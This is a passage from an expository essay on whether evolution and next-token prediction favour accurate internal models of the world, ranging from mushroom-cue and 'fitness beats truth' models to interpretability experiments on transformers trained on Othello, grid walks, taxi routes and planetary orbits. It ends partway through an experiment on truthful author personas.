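The mushroom example shows how reliable a cue must be to be worth following. Suppose that 80% of the poisonous mushrooms smell bitter, and so do 20% of the edible ones. An animal that avoids only bitter-smelling mushrooms skips 23% of all mushrooms, for an average loss of 0.23 units per mushroom. It also eats the 1% that are poisonous but don't smell bitter, which adds an average loss of 1 unit. Its total loss is 1.23 units per mushroom, so it would do better to ignore the smell and avoid every mushroom,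 which loses only 1 unit. If the smell were right 90% of the time, the animal would lose only 0.64 units by following it. Following the smell is better than avoiding every mushroom when the smell is right more than about 84% of the time.

Godfrey-Smith also distinguished two kinds of reliability. A detector has Jamesian reliability if it responds whenever its target is present, and Cartesian reliability if its target is present whenever it responds. The bitter smell accompanies 80% of poisonous mushrooms, but only 17% of bitter-smelling mushrooms are poisonous. A more sensitive detector would miss fewer poisonous mushrooms but raise more false alarms. The philosopher Bence Nanay uses this trade-off to generalise the "better safe than sorry" argument, and concludes that selection favours correctness only in representations that directly guide action.

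Rory Smead (2015) extended the study of learning to social situations, in which the environment includes other animals that may also be learning. Suppose two animals often meet over a carcass. One learns from experience whether its opponent backs down, and the other always stands its ground. The learner finds that standing firm leads to a fight and begins to give way, so the animal that learns nothing gets the food. Always standing firm works only while few animals do it, because two that do will always fight.

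Levinstein and Herrmann separate cases like these from cases in which selection merely fails to favour accuracy. When the penalties never change, the alarmist and the accurate animal do equally well, and having beliefs about mushrooms is no disadvantage. An animal facing the unreliable smell or the stubborn opponent does worse if it forms a belief from the evidence and acts on it. Similarly, a network may still have belief-like states, possibly wrong ones, about a subject on which training doesn't reward accuracy, but it may have none if training penalises their use.

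Levinstein and Herrmann also cite work by Smead (2009) on situations in which animals gain by misperceiving the payoffs of an interaction. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) gives a model in which such errors sustain cooperation. Suppose that an animal loses 1 unit by helping a neighbour, who gains 3. Selfish animals that see this accurately never help, and get nothing from one another. Two animals that wrongly perceive helping as good for themselves both help, and each gains 2. An accurate animal that meets a deluded one does better still, because it gains 3 units and gives up none. The delusion can therefore spread only if deluded animals are more likely than accurate ones to meet a deluded animal. With these numbers, the difference between the two probabilities must be greater than 1/3.

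### "Fitness beats truth"

Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue much more broadly that selection generally drives accurate perception to extinction. They compare perception to a computer desktop, which may show two files in the same folder although the computer stores them far apart on the disk. The false picture is more useful than an accurate one would be.

The argument relies on the fact that more of a resource is often not better. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog sees slightly salty and very salty pools as different colours, it has accurate information about salt. If it instead sees both as "bad" and moderately salty pools as "good", it has exactly the information it needs to lay its eggs,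 but it can't tell too little salt from too much.

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Kyle Stephens and colleagues, 2021) turned the argument into a theorem. The paper compares two strategies for choosing among resources. An animal using the "Truth" strategy works out which state of the world most probably caused each sensation, then picks the sensation whose most probable cause has the highest fitness value. An animal using the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the fitness values of all the possible causes for each sensation, weighted by their probabilities, then picks the sensation with the highest average.

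Their example has three foods and two sensations, which we can call a sweet smell and a sour smell:

| Food | Share of all food | Fitness value | Chance of smelling sweet | Chance of smelling sour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Sweet-smelling food is most likely B, and sour-smelling food is most likely C. The Truth strategy therefore compares B's value of 4 with C's value of 3 and chooses sweet food, which is worth 5 units on average. But sour food is worth 6.6 units on average because one sour-smelling item in five is the valuable food A, so the Fitness-only strategy chooses sour food.

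Prakash and colleagues consider all possible fitness values and all possible prior probabilities for the states of the world. They conclude that if there are *n* possible sensations, the probability that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). This lower bound is 0.5 for 5 sensations, 0.8 for 11 and 0.98 for 101. Fitness-only by definition prefers the sensation with the highest average fitness, so Truth can match it only by preferring the same one. They calculate that this becomes less likely as the number of sensations grows.

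The names of the strategies are misleading. To work out that sour food is worth 6.6, an animal needs to know that the food has a one-in-five chance of being A, which is information about the world. An animal using the Truth strategy has this information too, but discards it by keeping only the most probable cause. This is the same mistake as eating mushrooms because they are probably edible. The theorem shows that acting on a single best guess is worse than taking uncertainty into account, which someone who believes that perception is accurate can accept.

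Hoffman's side can reply that an animal need not do the calculation. Selection could simply build in a liking of 5 for sweet smells and 6.6 for sour ones, without any record of the foods behind them. This would work as long as the values of the foods stayed the same. But suppose an animal has had enough of the nutrient in food A, and the value of A falls from 20 to 2. Sweet food is now worth 3.6 units on average and sour food 3.0. An animal with only the built-in likings still chooses sour food, while one that keeps track of the probabilities can recalculate and switch to sweet.

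Prakash and colleagues claim that their theorem also covers changing fitness values, because both strategies face the same values at any moment. The claim is correct for a Fitness-only animal that recalculates its averages, but to do this it has to keep the probabilities of the states of the world.

### One perceptual system, many goals

Hoffman's group also ran simulations that used a different definition of truth. A perceptual system counted as accurate if it preserved order, meaning that no sensation covered both low and high amounts of a resource while another covered the amounts in between. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez reconstructed the model with bananas that range from green through yellow to black and are most nutritious when yellow. A visual system sorts the colours into four categories, and the animal always picks a banana from the highest-ranked category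 available. The best order-preserving system scored an average of 0.48, because it had to rank black bananas with or above yellow ones. The best system overall, which put green and black bananas in the same low category, scored 0.67.

Martínez objects that the animal in this model responds to a single cue and has only one use for it. He describes a second model, inspired by a decision that some bark beetles face, with two possible responses, each best in a different context. The perceptual system has no information about the context, so the most useful signal reports the objective quantity and leaves the choice to a later stage that has more information. For example, an animal short of salt should eat salty food, and one with too much should avoid it. If the tongue has no information about the level of salt in the blood, its most useful signal is how salty the food is. Martínez adds that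 he is arguing against scepticism about tracking the objective world, and that even a system tuned only to usefulness may track truths about what is useful.

Berke and colleagues tested the effect of having many goals. In their simulations, a resource comes in 11 amounts, and an animal sees each amount as red or green. It knows its current goal and chooses the colour that is better for that goal on average, but it can't change which amounts look red. They base this restriction on evidence that people's goals and knowledge don't change what they see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them.

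Each simulated population had 1,000 animals, which made 100 choices per generation and reproduced in proportion to their success. The starting colours were random, and only about 1% of the 2,048 possible colourings preserve order. After 1,500 generations, the most common colouring preserved order in this share of the simulations:

| Number of possible goals | Simulations in which an order-preserving system won |
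|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Two goals were enough if they were very different. When their payoffs overlapped by only about 10%, an order-preserving system won every time. For example, if the frog also eats fly larvae that live in fresh water, a system that makes fresh and very salty pools look alike helps it choose where to lay eggs but makes food harder to find.

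With 2,000 goals, most of the animals in these simulations saw roughly the lower half of the amounts in one colour and the upper half in the other, which is a correct but very coarse picture of the resource. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) makes a stronger claim about spatial perception. It argues that animals need an internal model of space with nearly the same geometry as real space, in which, for instance, straight lines stay nearly straight.

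*Between Interface and Truth* (Dalla Riva, 2026) explains these results mathematically. In the model, an animal has one fixed way of sorting states of the world into sensations, and for each task it must estimate how much the current state is worth. Dalla Riva proves that the animal's average squared error depends only on which states it fails to distinguish and how much those states differ in value on each task. For example, suppose a fresh pool and a very salty pool are equally common. Both are worth 1 for laying eggs, but for finding larvae the fresh pool is worth 8 and the salty pool 2. A frog that can't tell the pools apart makes no error about eggs. Its best estimate for larvae is 5, which is off by 3 for either pool, so the squared error is 9. If the two tasks are equally frequent, the average squared error is 4.5.

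Selection therefore preserves the distinctions that tasks require, as far as the animal's capacity allows. Dalla Riva calls this ecological veridicality and treats "fitness beats truth" as the special case of a single task. The animal's picture of the world may still be incomplete, because distinctions that no task requires can disappear without reducing fitness.

Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, worked through every case in a world of four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. Three of their representations show how the winner depends on the task:

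| What the animal can distinguish | Information about the world | Best accuracy: first digit | Best accuracy: second digit | Best accuracy: whether the digits differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first digit | 1 bit | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| All states except 00 from 10 | 1.5 bits | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| All four states | 2 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An animal that needs only the first digit does better with 1 bit than with 1.5 bits, because the single bit identifies that digit. But adding distinctions that use no extra resources never lowers the best accuracy a representation allows. If each bit used resources worth 0.2 of the value of a correct answer, seeing only the first digit would be worth 0.8 on the first task, and seeing everything would be worth 0.6. Less accurate perception can therefore do better because accuracy uses resources or because capacity is limited, even when the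 extra information does no harm.

Environmental change can make accurate beliefs more or less useful. Angelucci et al. argue in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* that when the environment can change, seemingly useless information increases fitness, up to a point, because it may become useful later. *Fitness and Overfitness* (2025) reports that rapid change selects for models simpler than the environment, because a complex model needs time to find the right hypothesis after each change. These findings are compatible. An animal that already senses salt levels accurately can use that ability when its food moves to saltier water, but one that has to learn a detailed new model of its surroundings may still be learning when they change again.

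### How far the comparison with predictors goes

A predictor is scored only on accuracy, which removes the main reason to err on the side of caution. If 5% of mushrooms are poisonous, a forecast of 0.05 minimizes expected log loss, however harmful the poison. Always forecasting 0.99 would give an average loss of 6.3 bits, compared with 0.29 bits for the accurate forecast. Using the bitter smell, which was right 80% of the time but which the animal did better to ignore, would lower a predictor's loss by about 0.06 bits per mushroom. A predictor that kept only the most probable outcome, as the Truth strategy does with causes, would give poison a probability of zero and receive an infinite loss the first time a mushroom was poisonous.

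But a predictor is rewarded only for predicting its next observation accurately. If a frog-keeper's log records only whether eggs hatched, a predictor can treat fresh and very salty pools alike without losing accuracy, but it has to distinguish them if the log also records how many larvae were in each pool. Dalla Riva's condition resembles the one for causal states, which merge two pasts only if they have the same implications for everything that could follow. Ordinary text discusses the same things for many different purposes, so predicting it is more like having 2,000 goals than one.

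The argument from many goals also assumes that perception stays fixed when the goal changes. A transformer partly satisfies this assumption. In the language models described earlier, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so if a description of a pool comes before a question about it, the network's vectors for the description can't depend on whether the question is about eggs or larvae. If the question comes first, it can affect those vectors, and the network can leave out of them whatever the question doesn't require.

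A network's vectors also contain thousands of numbers, whereas the simulated animals saw two colours. Berke and colleagues expect their result to hold only if tasks far outnumber the dimensions of perception, because with enough dimensions, perception could specialise in each task separately. A large network might therefore handle common kinds of question with separate shortcuts and need a general picture of the pool only for the rest.

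In *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015), an organism's fitness depends on both its errors and the resources it uses to process information. A network's limited size has a similar effect, so training can drop distinctions that rarely matter. In Dalla Riva's simulations, some sets of tasks gave certain states almost the same value. Populations facing these tasks seldom evolved to distinguish all the states, yet their average errors were lower than those of the population that distinguished them most often. A network can therefore have a low loss and an incomplete picture of the world, because the missing distinctions hardly affect its score.

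Pre-training doesn't reward false beliefs for their effects on how others behave. The text is already written, so a predictor can't change what comes next by being stubborn or by holding a delusion that would make others more cooperative. Further training on people's ratings reintroduces this kind of reward, because a rater can score a false answer highly for being pleasant to read.

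## Experiments on small networks whose true world is known

A trained network may not track a truth even if doing so would help it predict. Whether it does is hard to check with ordinary text, because nobody can list all the facts that influenced each word. Researchers instead build small artificial worlds, such as a board game or a grid of streets, in which they know every state and every rule. They train a network only to predict sequences from such a world, then compare the network's internal states with the world's true states, which never appear in the training data.

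Researchers use probes to test whether the network has information about the world's state, and edit its vectors to test whether it uses that information. Some test only the network's behaviour, in situations that its training data left out. These tests can give conflicting results, and much of the dispute over whether networks have world models arises because researchers rely on different tests.

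### Beliefs about a hidden state

Even a network that has learned exactly how its world works must still infer which state the world is in. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a machine that repeats a cycle of three steps. It emits 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who knows the cycle, but not where in it the machine is, should start by giving each step a probability of 1/3 and then update by Bayes' rule:

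| Digits seen so far | Next step is "emit 0" | Next step is "emit 1" | Next step is "emit a random digit" | Forecast for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The observer's optimal "belief" is just the set of probabilities of the three steps. The sequences 01 and 10 lead to the same forecast for the next digit but to different beliefs, so the forecasts for the digit after that differ. That digit is certain to be 0 after 01, but it is 1 with probability 3/4 after 10.

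Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of machines like this one. Their main example has three hidden states and emits three letters. The three probabilities in a belief add up to 1, so each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For this machine, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

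The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on the letters alone, then used linear regression to map its final vectors, each with 64 numbers, onto the triangle. The result closely matched the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually and became more exact as the loss fell. A regression fitted to a fifth of the inputs worked about as well on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the inputs, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals from arbitrary data.

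For this machine, though, the forecast for the next letter reveals the belief, so any network with accurate forecasts would contain the information somewhere. A second machine, which gives a harder test, emits two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can reach 36 different optimal beliefs about it, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. A network that kept only what it needed for that forecast would merge the beliefs that share one.

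Shai and colleagues found that the network kept different beliefs apart. They compared the distances between its representations of those beliefs with the distances between the beliefs themselves, and the fit had an R-squared of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Differences between the next-digit forecasts fitted the distances between representations much less well, with an R-squared of 0.31. No single layer contained all of this structure, so the researchers had to combine the vectors from all four layers to see it. They suggest that the network keeps these distinctions because they will affect later forecasts. The experiment supports this hypothesis but does not establish it, since a transformer could reread its input instead of keeping the distinctions.

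These experiments test whether the networks contain information about the beliefs, not whether they use it. Shai and colleagues did not edit the beliefs to see whether the forecasts changed, and they say it remains unknown whether the networks contain a mechanism for Bayesian updating. They also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the second machine perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly, so the linear encoding comes from training and is not required by the task. According to *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, Piotrowski and colleagues later proposed and tested a mechanism by which attention could update such beliefs, and Riechers and colleagues extended the analysis to recurrent networks and a broader class of machines.

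### A map made by averaging

The grid-walker study, published in 2026, showed how a transformer computes the state of its world. Its walkers start at the centre of a grid and take 20 steps, each one square left, right, up or down. In the simplest version, they must end where they began. A walker that has gone right, right, up, right and down is three squares to the right of its start, with 15 steps left. Its next step is left with probability 0.36, up or down with probability 0.24 each, and right with probability 0.16. The same five steps in another order would give the same probabilities, so the walker's position and the time are a sufficient statistic for predicting its next step.

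The transformers computed this statistic in their first attention block. Attention gave nearly equal weight to every earlier step, and each step contributed a vector for its direction. Left and right had opposite vectors, as did up and down. The average of these vectors encodes the net displacement divided by the number of steps, which for this walker is three fifths of a square to the right. Another part of the result encoded the time.

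Other versions of the task gave the walker two possible destinations or put obstacles in its way, which changed the next-step probabilities but left the grid the same. Just after the attention block, networks trained on different versions had almost the same representation. Their similarity was 0.95 to 0.97 for the well-trained networks, on a scale where 1 means identical apart from rotation and size. The similarity fell sharply in later layers, which turned the shared representation into the predictions each version required.

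The study gives only indirect evidence that the networks used the map, because it included no edits. Position and time accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the vectors just after attention, so the later layers had little else to compute a forecast from.

The study also trained 60 recurrent networks, which reached the same optimal loss. Probes could read position and time from their internal states too, but the map was mixed with other information, and no separate stage of the computation isolated it. The task required both kinds of network to track the same information, but how they organised it depended on their architecture. Anyone who looked only for a separate map like the transformer's would wrongly conclude that the recurrent networks had no world model.

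### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so one has to follow the whole game to know who owns a square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 symbols, and nothing in the data stated the rules or which squares were neighbours. In new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move. Its error rate on ordinary games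 was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A small neural network used as a probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares. Because a powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves, they also trained the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose vectors preserve some of those traces. That probe misclassified about 26% of squares. The trained network must therefore have done most of the computation needed to track the board.

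To test whether the network uses its internal board, Li and colleagues changed the colour of one square in it and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for those made before the edit. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network represents the board by the standard set out earlier, which includes the possibility of error, because when the internal board is wrong, the network predicts moves that suit the wrong board.

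Simple linear probes had failed, with errors on at least 20% of squares, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network's encoding was nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg instead trained a linear probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. It was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for a probe trained on black and white. Because the rules are the same for both players, this encoding allows the network to use one procedure on every turn. Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's internal board by adding a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty". A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers described the world differently from the way the network encodes it.

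The result holds for more than one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board, with very similar features.

The network may not always work out the whole board before it identifies the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, it sometimes computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler method may be enough. Edits to the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, which suggests that the network uses more than one method.

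OthelloGPT also seems to rely on many narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the activity of individual neurons with decision trees, which combine simple conditions. For example, a neuron might be active when one square holds the current player's disc, the next holds the opponent's and the one beyond is empty. A substantial fraction of neurons followed such rules. Replacing these neurons with the decision trees preserved most of the network's accuracy, and disabling them damaged specific abilities. The trees only partly captured the rest of the computation, which was spread over many neurons. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis that described an Othello network's computations as "bags of heuristics".

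A human player learns one rule for trapping discs and applies it everywhere. The network started with 60 unrelated symbols, so a pattern it learned in one row did not automatically carry over to the next. It could learn separate rules for different parts of the board and still get nearly every prediction right. The network tracks the state of the game and uses that information, but its version of the rules is piecemeal. Piecemeal rules could fail in situations that the training games rarely covered, even if they worked almost perfectly in ordinary ones.

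### Taxi routes without a street map

A system can also make mostly legal predictions without tracking anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when the chosen column is full.

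They therefore designed tests that compare longer continuations. Two taxi routes with the same destination should allow the same further turns if they have reached the same intersection, and some different ones if they have not. For their main experiment, they represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence contained a starting point, a destination, and then directions such as "north" or "east". Some networks learned from the shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points, and others from random routes.

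By the usual standards, the networks did very well. They produced valid routes between new pairs of places 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were indeed the shortest. The longer tests, and an experiment with detours, gave a different impression:

| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
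| Probe identifies the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Two routes to the same state allow the same continuations | 10% | 50% |
| Network recognises continuations that distinguish two states | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% chance | 0% | 97% |

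In the detour experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The training sequences of shortest routes averaged about 40 tokens. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes that long would include at least one detour. About a third of the routes failed, so a single detour was probably enough to make most routes fail.

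Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that a network's routes implied. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that could exist only as flyovers. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes to which they had added random mistakes as often as the network made them. This map was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes alone did not explain the errors in the network's map.

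The test that compares two routes to the same state is strict. A turn counts as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%, and a single difference between the continuations allowed after each route counts as a failure, so two nearly identical forecasts can fail. The failures after detours are harder to dismiss. A probe could usually find the current intersection in the vectors of the network trained on shortest routes, but the network could not use that information to complete the route from an unexpected place.

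A network trained on shortest routes could score very well without learning to recover from a wrong turn, because those routes never require it. The network trained on random routes, which include many inefficient turns, coped well with detours. It was also larger and trained on about 30 times as many routes, so the variety of routes may not be the only explanation.

The same tests also gave different results for two Othello networks. The one trained on random games passed and played nearly perfectly after unexpected moves. The other, trained by Li and colleagues on tournament games, failed as soon as its opponents departed from normal play. It had fewer games to learn from, only about 140,000, and they were less varied because experts avoid most legal moves.

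Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks to predict several tokens ahead instead of only the next one. On artificial street networks, they compared the internal states for pairs of routes with the same goal and the same next position. The average similarity, where 1 means that the two state vectors point in the same direction, was 0.22 after ordinary training and 0.32 after training to predict four tokens ahead.

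Training networks to look ahead also created a new kind of error. In a small example, the only two paths were A to C to E and B to D to E. Because D also leads to E, a model trained to predict two steps ahead strengthened a step from A to D, even though no such step exists. Zhong and colleagues reduced such errors by adding penalties that tie each look-ahead forecast to the internal state the network later reaches. They report that this also made networks trained on the Manhattan taxi data more robust. However, the penalties are part of the training score, so these networks are no longer trained only to predict the next token.

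### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits would make the same advance. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its forecasts had an R-squared above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

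The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training it further to output the force on each planet, using a small number of correct examples. Its new predictions were poor. To find the law behind them, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one of the masses, and it did not include distance.

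The task seems fair even though a planet's mass can barely be inferred from its path around a much heavier sun, because the researchers gave the network two correct force values from every system. Within a system, only distance could then explain how the force changed. As a check, they gave the true masses and distances to a simple method that predicts each force from the most similar examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this method's answers in all five samples.

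The force experiment belongs to a more general method, which they call an inductive bias probe. A few examples are always compatible with many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way instead of another. The method tests whether a network generalises as if it were using a particular world model. In a simple case, the world is a track with five positions, and each token moves a counter right, moves it left or leaves it in place. From position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The probe then works as follows:

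1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1. Both of these sequences get the label of position 2.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on a small set of labelled sequences.
3. Ask it to label sequences that it has not seen with labels.
4. Repeat this with many new sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time.
5. Measure how often sequences that end in the same position get the same label, and how often sequences that end in different positions get different ones.

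If the network treats the position where a sequence ends as the important fact about it, then after learning the label of one sequence, it should give the same label to every other sequence that ends at that position. The method needs no assumption about how the network encodes the position.

Most networks did fairly well on tracks with few positions and worse on longer ones, and the transformer did worse than the recurrent networks. On Othello, where the true state is the board, the pre-trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A perfect score on each is 1. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Pre-training therefore did not make the network more likely to generalise by board.

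Vafa and colleagues suspected that the network was grouping boards by their legal moves. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and a network that only has to predict the next move can treat them alike. They repeated the measurement separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 for telling boards apart in the first group and 0.63 in the second, and the other four architectures showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, the board it produced often had some wrong squares but the correct set of legal moves.

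This result can be consistent with the nearly perfect probes and successful edits in the earlier Othello experiments, because the tests measure different things. Probes and edits show what a network contains and uses when it predicts moves, while the inductive bias probe shows what it relies on when it learns a new task from very few examples. A network can use the board to predict moves without relying on it for every other task. The Othello part of the inductive bias test was also narrow, because it used only 210 ten-move openings, all with the same moves in different orders.

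Pre-training did help with more ordinary questions about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to say whether black or white had more discs, the pre-trained transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one without pre-training. Counting discs requires information about the whole board, so the pre-trained network must have had much of that information.

### Ellipses or forces

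*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to find Newton's law to how the orbit network received its data. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own token. Each token began training with a random vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions started out no more alike than those for distant ones. The network had to learn from the data which tokens stood for nearby places.

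It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues looked for the direction in the token vectors that best matched each coordinate, the R-squared was 0.86. On the network's map, a circular orbit became a blurred cloud of points. A network that represents distances badly can hardly learn how gravity depends on distance. In a simpler test with waves in one dimension, doubling the number of intervals made the unexplained part of the map about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the training data cut it by a little more than half. Using fewer intervals would therefore help, but would also make the positions less precise.

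Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But when a network predicts many steps ahead, it uses its own forecasts as input, and small errors quickly built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than the best networks that used tokens, whatever the amount of training data.

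Even so, the network did not settle on Newton's method. The deciding factor was how many past positions it could see:

| What a linear probe could read | Network that saw 2 positions | Network that saw 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet (R-squared) | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Size and orientation of the ellipse (R-squared) | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's method can predict a planet's next position from its last two. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, the sun's pull at that distance is 1, and we observe the planet every 0.2 units of time. Its last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). If it repeated its last movement, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull moves it about 1 × 0.2<sup>2</sup>, or 0.04, towards the sun, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions can hardly predict the next one without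 computing something like this pull.

A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Liu and colleagues found that longer contexts gave more accurate forecasts, which they attribute to an ellipse being less sensitive to noise when it is fitted to many points. So the network with the more law-like internal states predicted less accurately. This resembles the earlier cases where a model that omitted a real influence could forecast better, although here the ellipse is correct and the network lacks only an explanation for it.

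Training on the same orbits with the same score therefore produced either a network that fitted curves or one that came closer to applying physical laws, depending on the input available to it. The score rewards accuracy however the network achieves it, and training tends to find the method that the architecture and the data make easiest. Liu and colleagues call prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model, because they reserve the term for the mechanism that generates the data.

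But an orbit's elliptical shape is also a truth about it. A single observation doesn't reveal an orbit's size or orientation, so a network that works them out and uses them is tracking a latent variable, even though it doesn't track the law that makes the orbit an ellipse. These experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that accurate prediction always leads to the underlying law, but not against the claim that predictors can track facts about what they predict. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not edit the encoded forces or ellipses to see whether the forecasts changed. Their result also doesn't show that the original network, with its blurred map, was fitting ellipses.

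The difference between the two methods would matter if a passing star knocked the planet into a new orbit. After two more observations, a network given only the latest two positions would have data only from the new orbit and could predict as before. A network given the latest 100 would still have 98 from the old orbit, and it might continue along the wrong ellipse, much as the taxi network went wrong after a detour. Liu and colleagues expect models based on mechanisms to do better in unfamiliar situations, but they describe this as speculation and did not test it.

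## Whether predicting text rewards telling true statements from false ones

The networks in the artificial worlds learned from reliable records, in which every Othello move was legal and every taxi route followed real streets. But people's writing includes mistakes, lies and jokes. A system can predict false statements well without an internal state that marks them as false, as with the posts on the Moon-landing forum.

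Tracking whether statements are true lowers a predictor's loss only if the falsehood of one statement carries information about later words. Suppose a predictor reads quiz sheets one answer at a time. Half the contestants have prepared and get 95% of their answers right, and the other half get 50% right. Before reading anything, the predictor should give the next answer a 0.725 chance of being right. After one right answer the chance rises to 0.79, and after one wrong answer it falls to 0.54. This adjustment lowers the loss from predicting whether the next answer is right by about 0.04 bits on average.

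A predictor could make the same adjustment without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, by learning that people who name Sydney as the capital of Australia often name Toronto as the capital of Canada. But a quiz with 1,000 questions has almost 500,000 pairs of questions. Storing 1,000 right answers and a running estimate of the contestant's reliability takes much less capacity than storing a link for each pair.

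### Inferring who is writing

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models can group together authors who are usually right. No author is right about everything, but these authors may have other things in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can use these shared features to infer from a text whether its author belongs to the group, which the researchers call a persona, and predict the rest of the text accordingly. If they are right, a model that has recognised a truthful author can predict true statements about subjects it has never seen that author cover.

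The researchers tested this with invented arithmetic. Each of four operators had two interpretations, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. For example, the true result of applying an operator to 3 and 2 might be 5, by addition, and the false result 1, by subtraction. Every equation began with a symbol for its source. They trained a small transformer on equations in which sources A, B and C used all four operators, but D, E, F and G used only three. They then tested how it completed equations in which D, E, F and G used the remaining operator.

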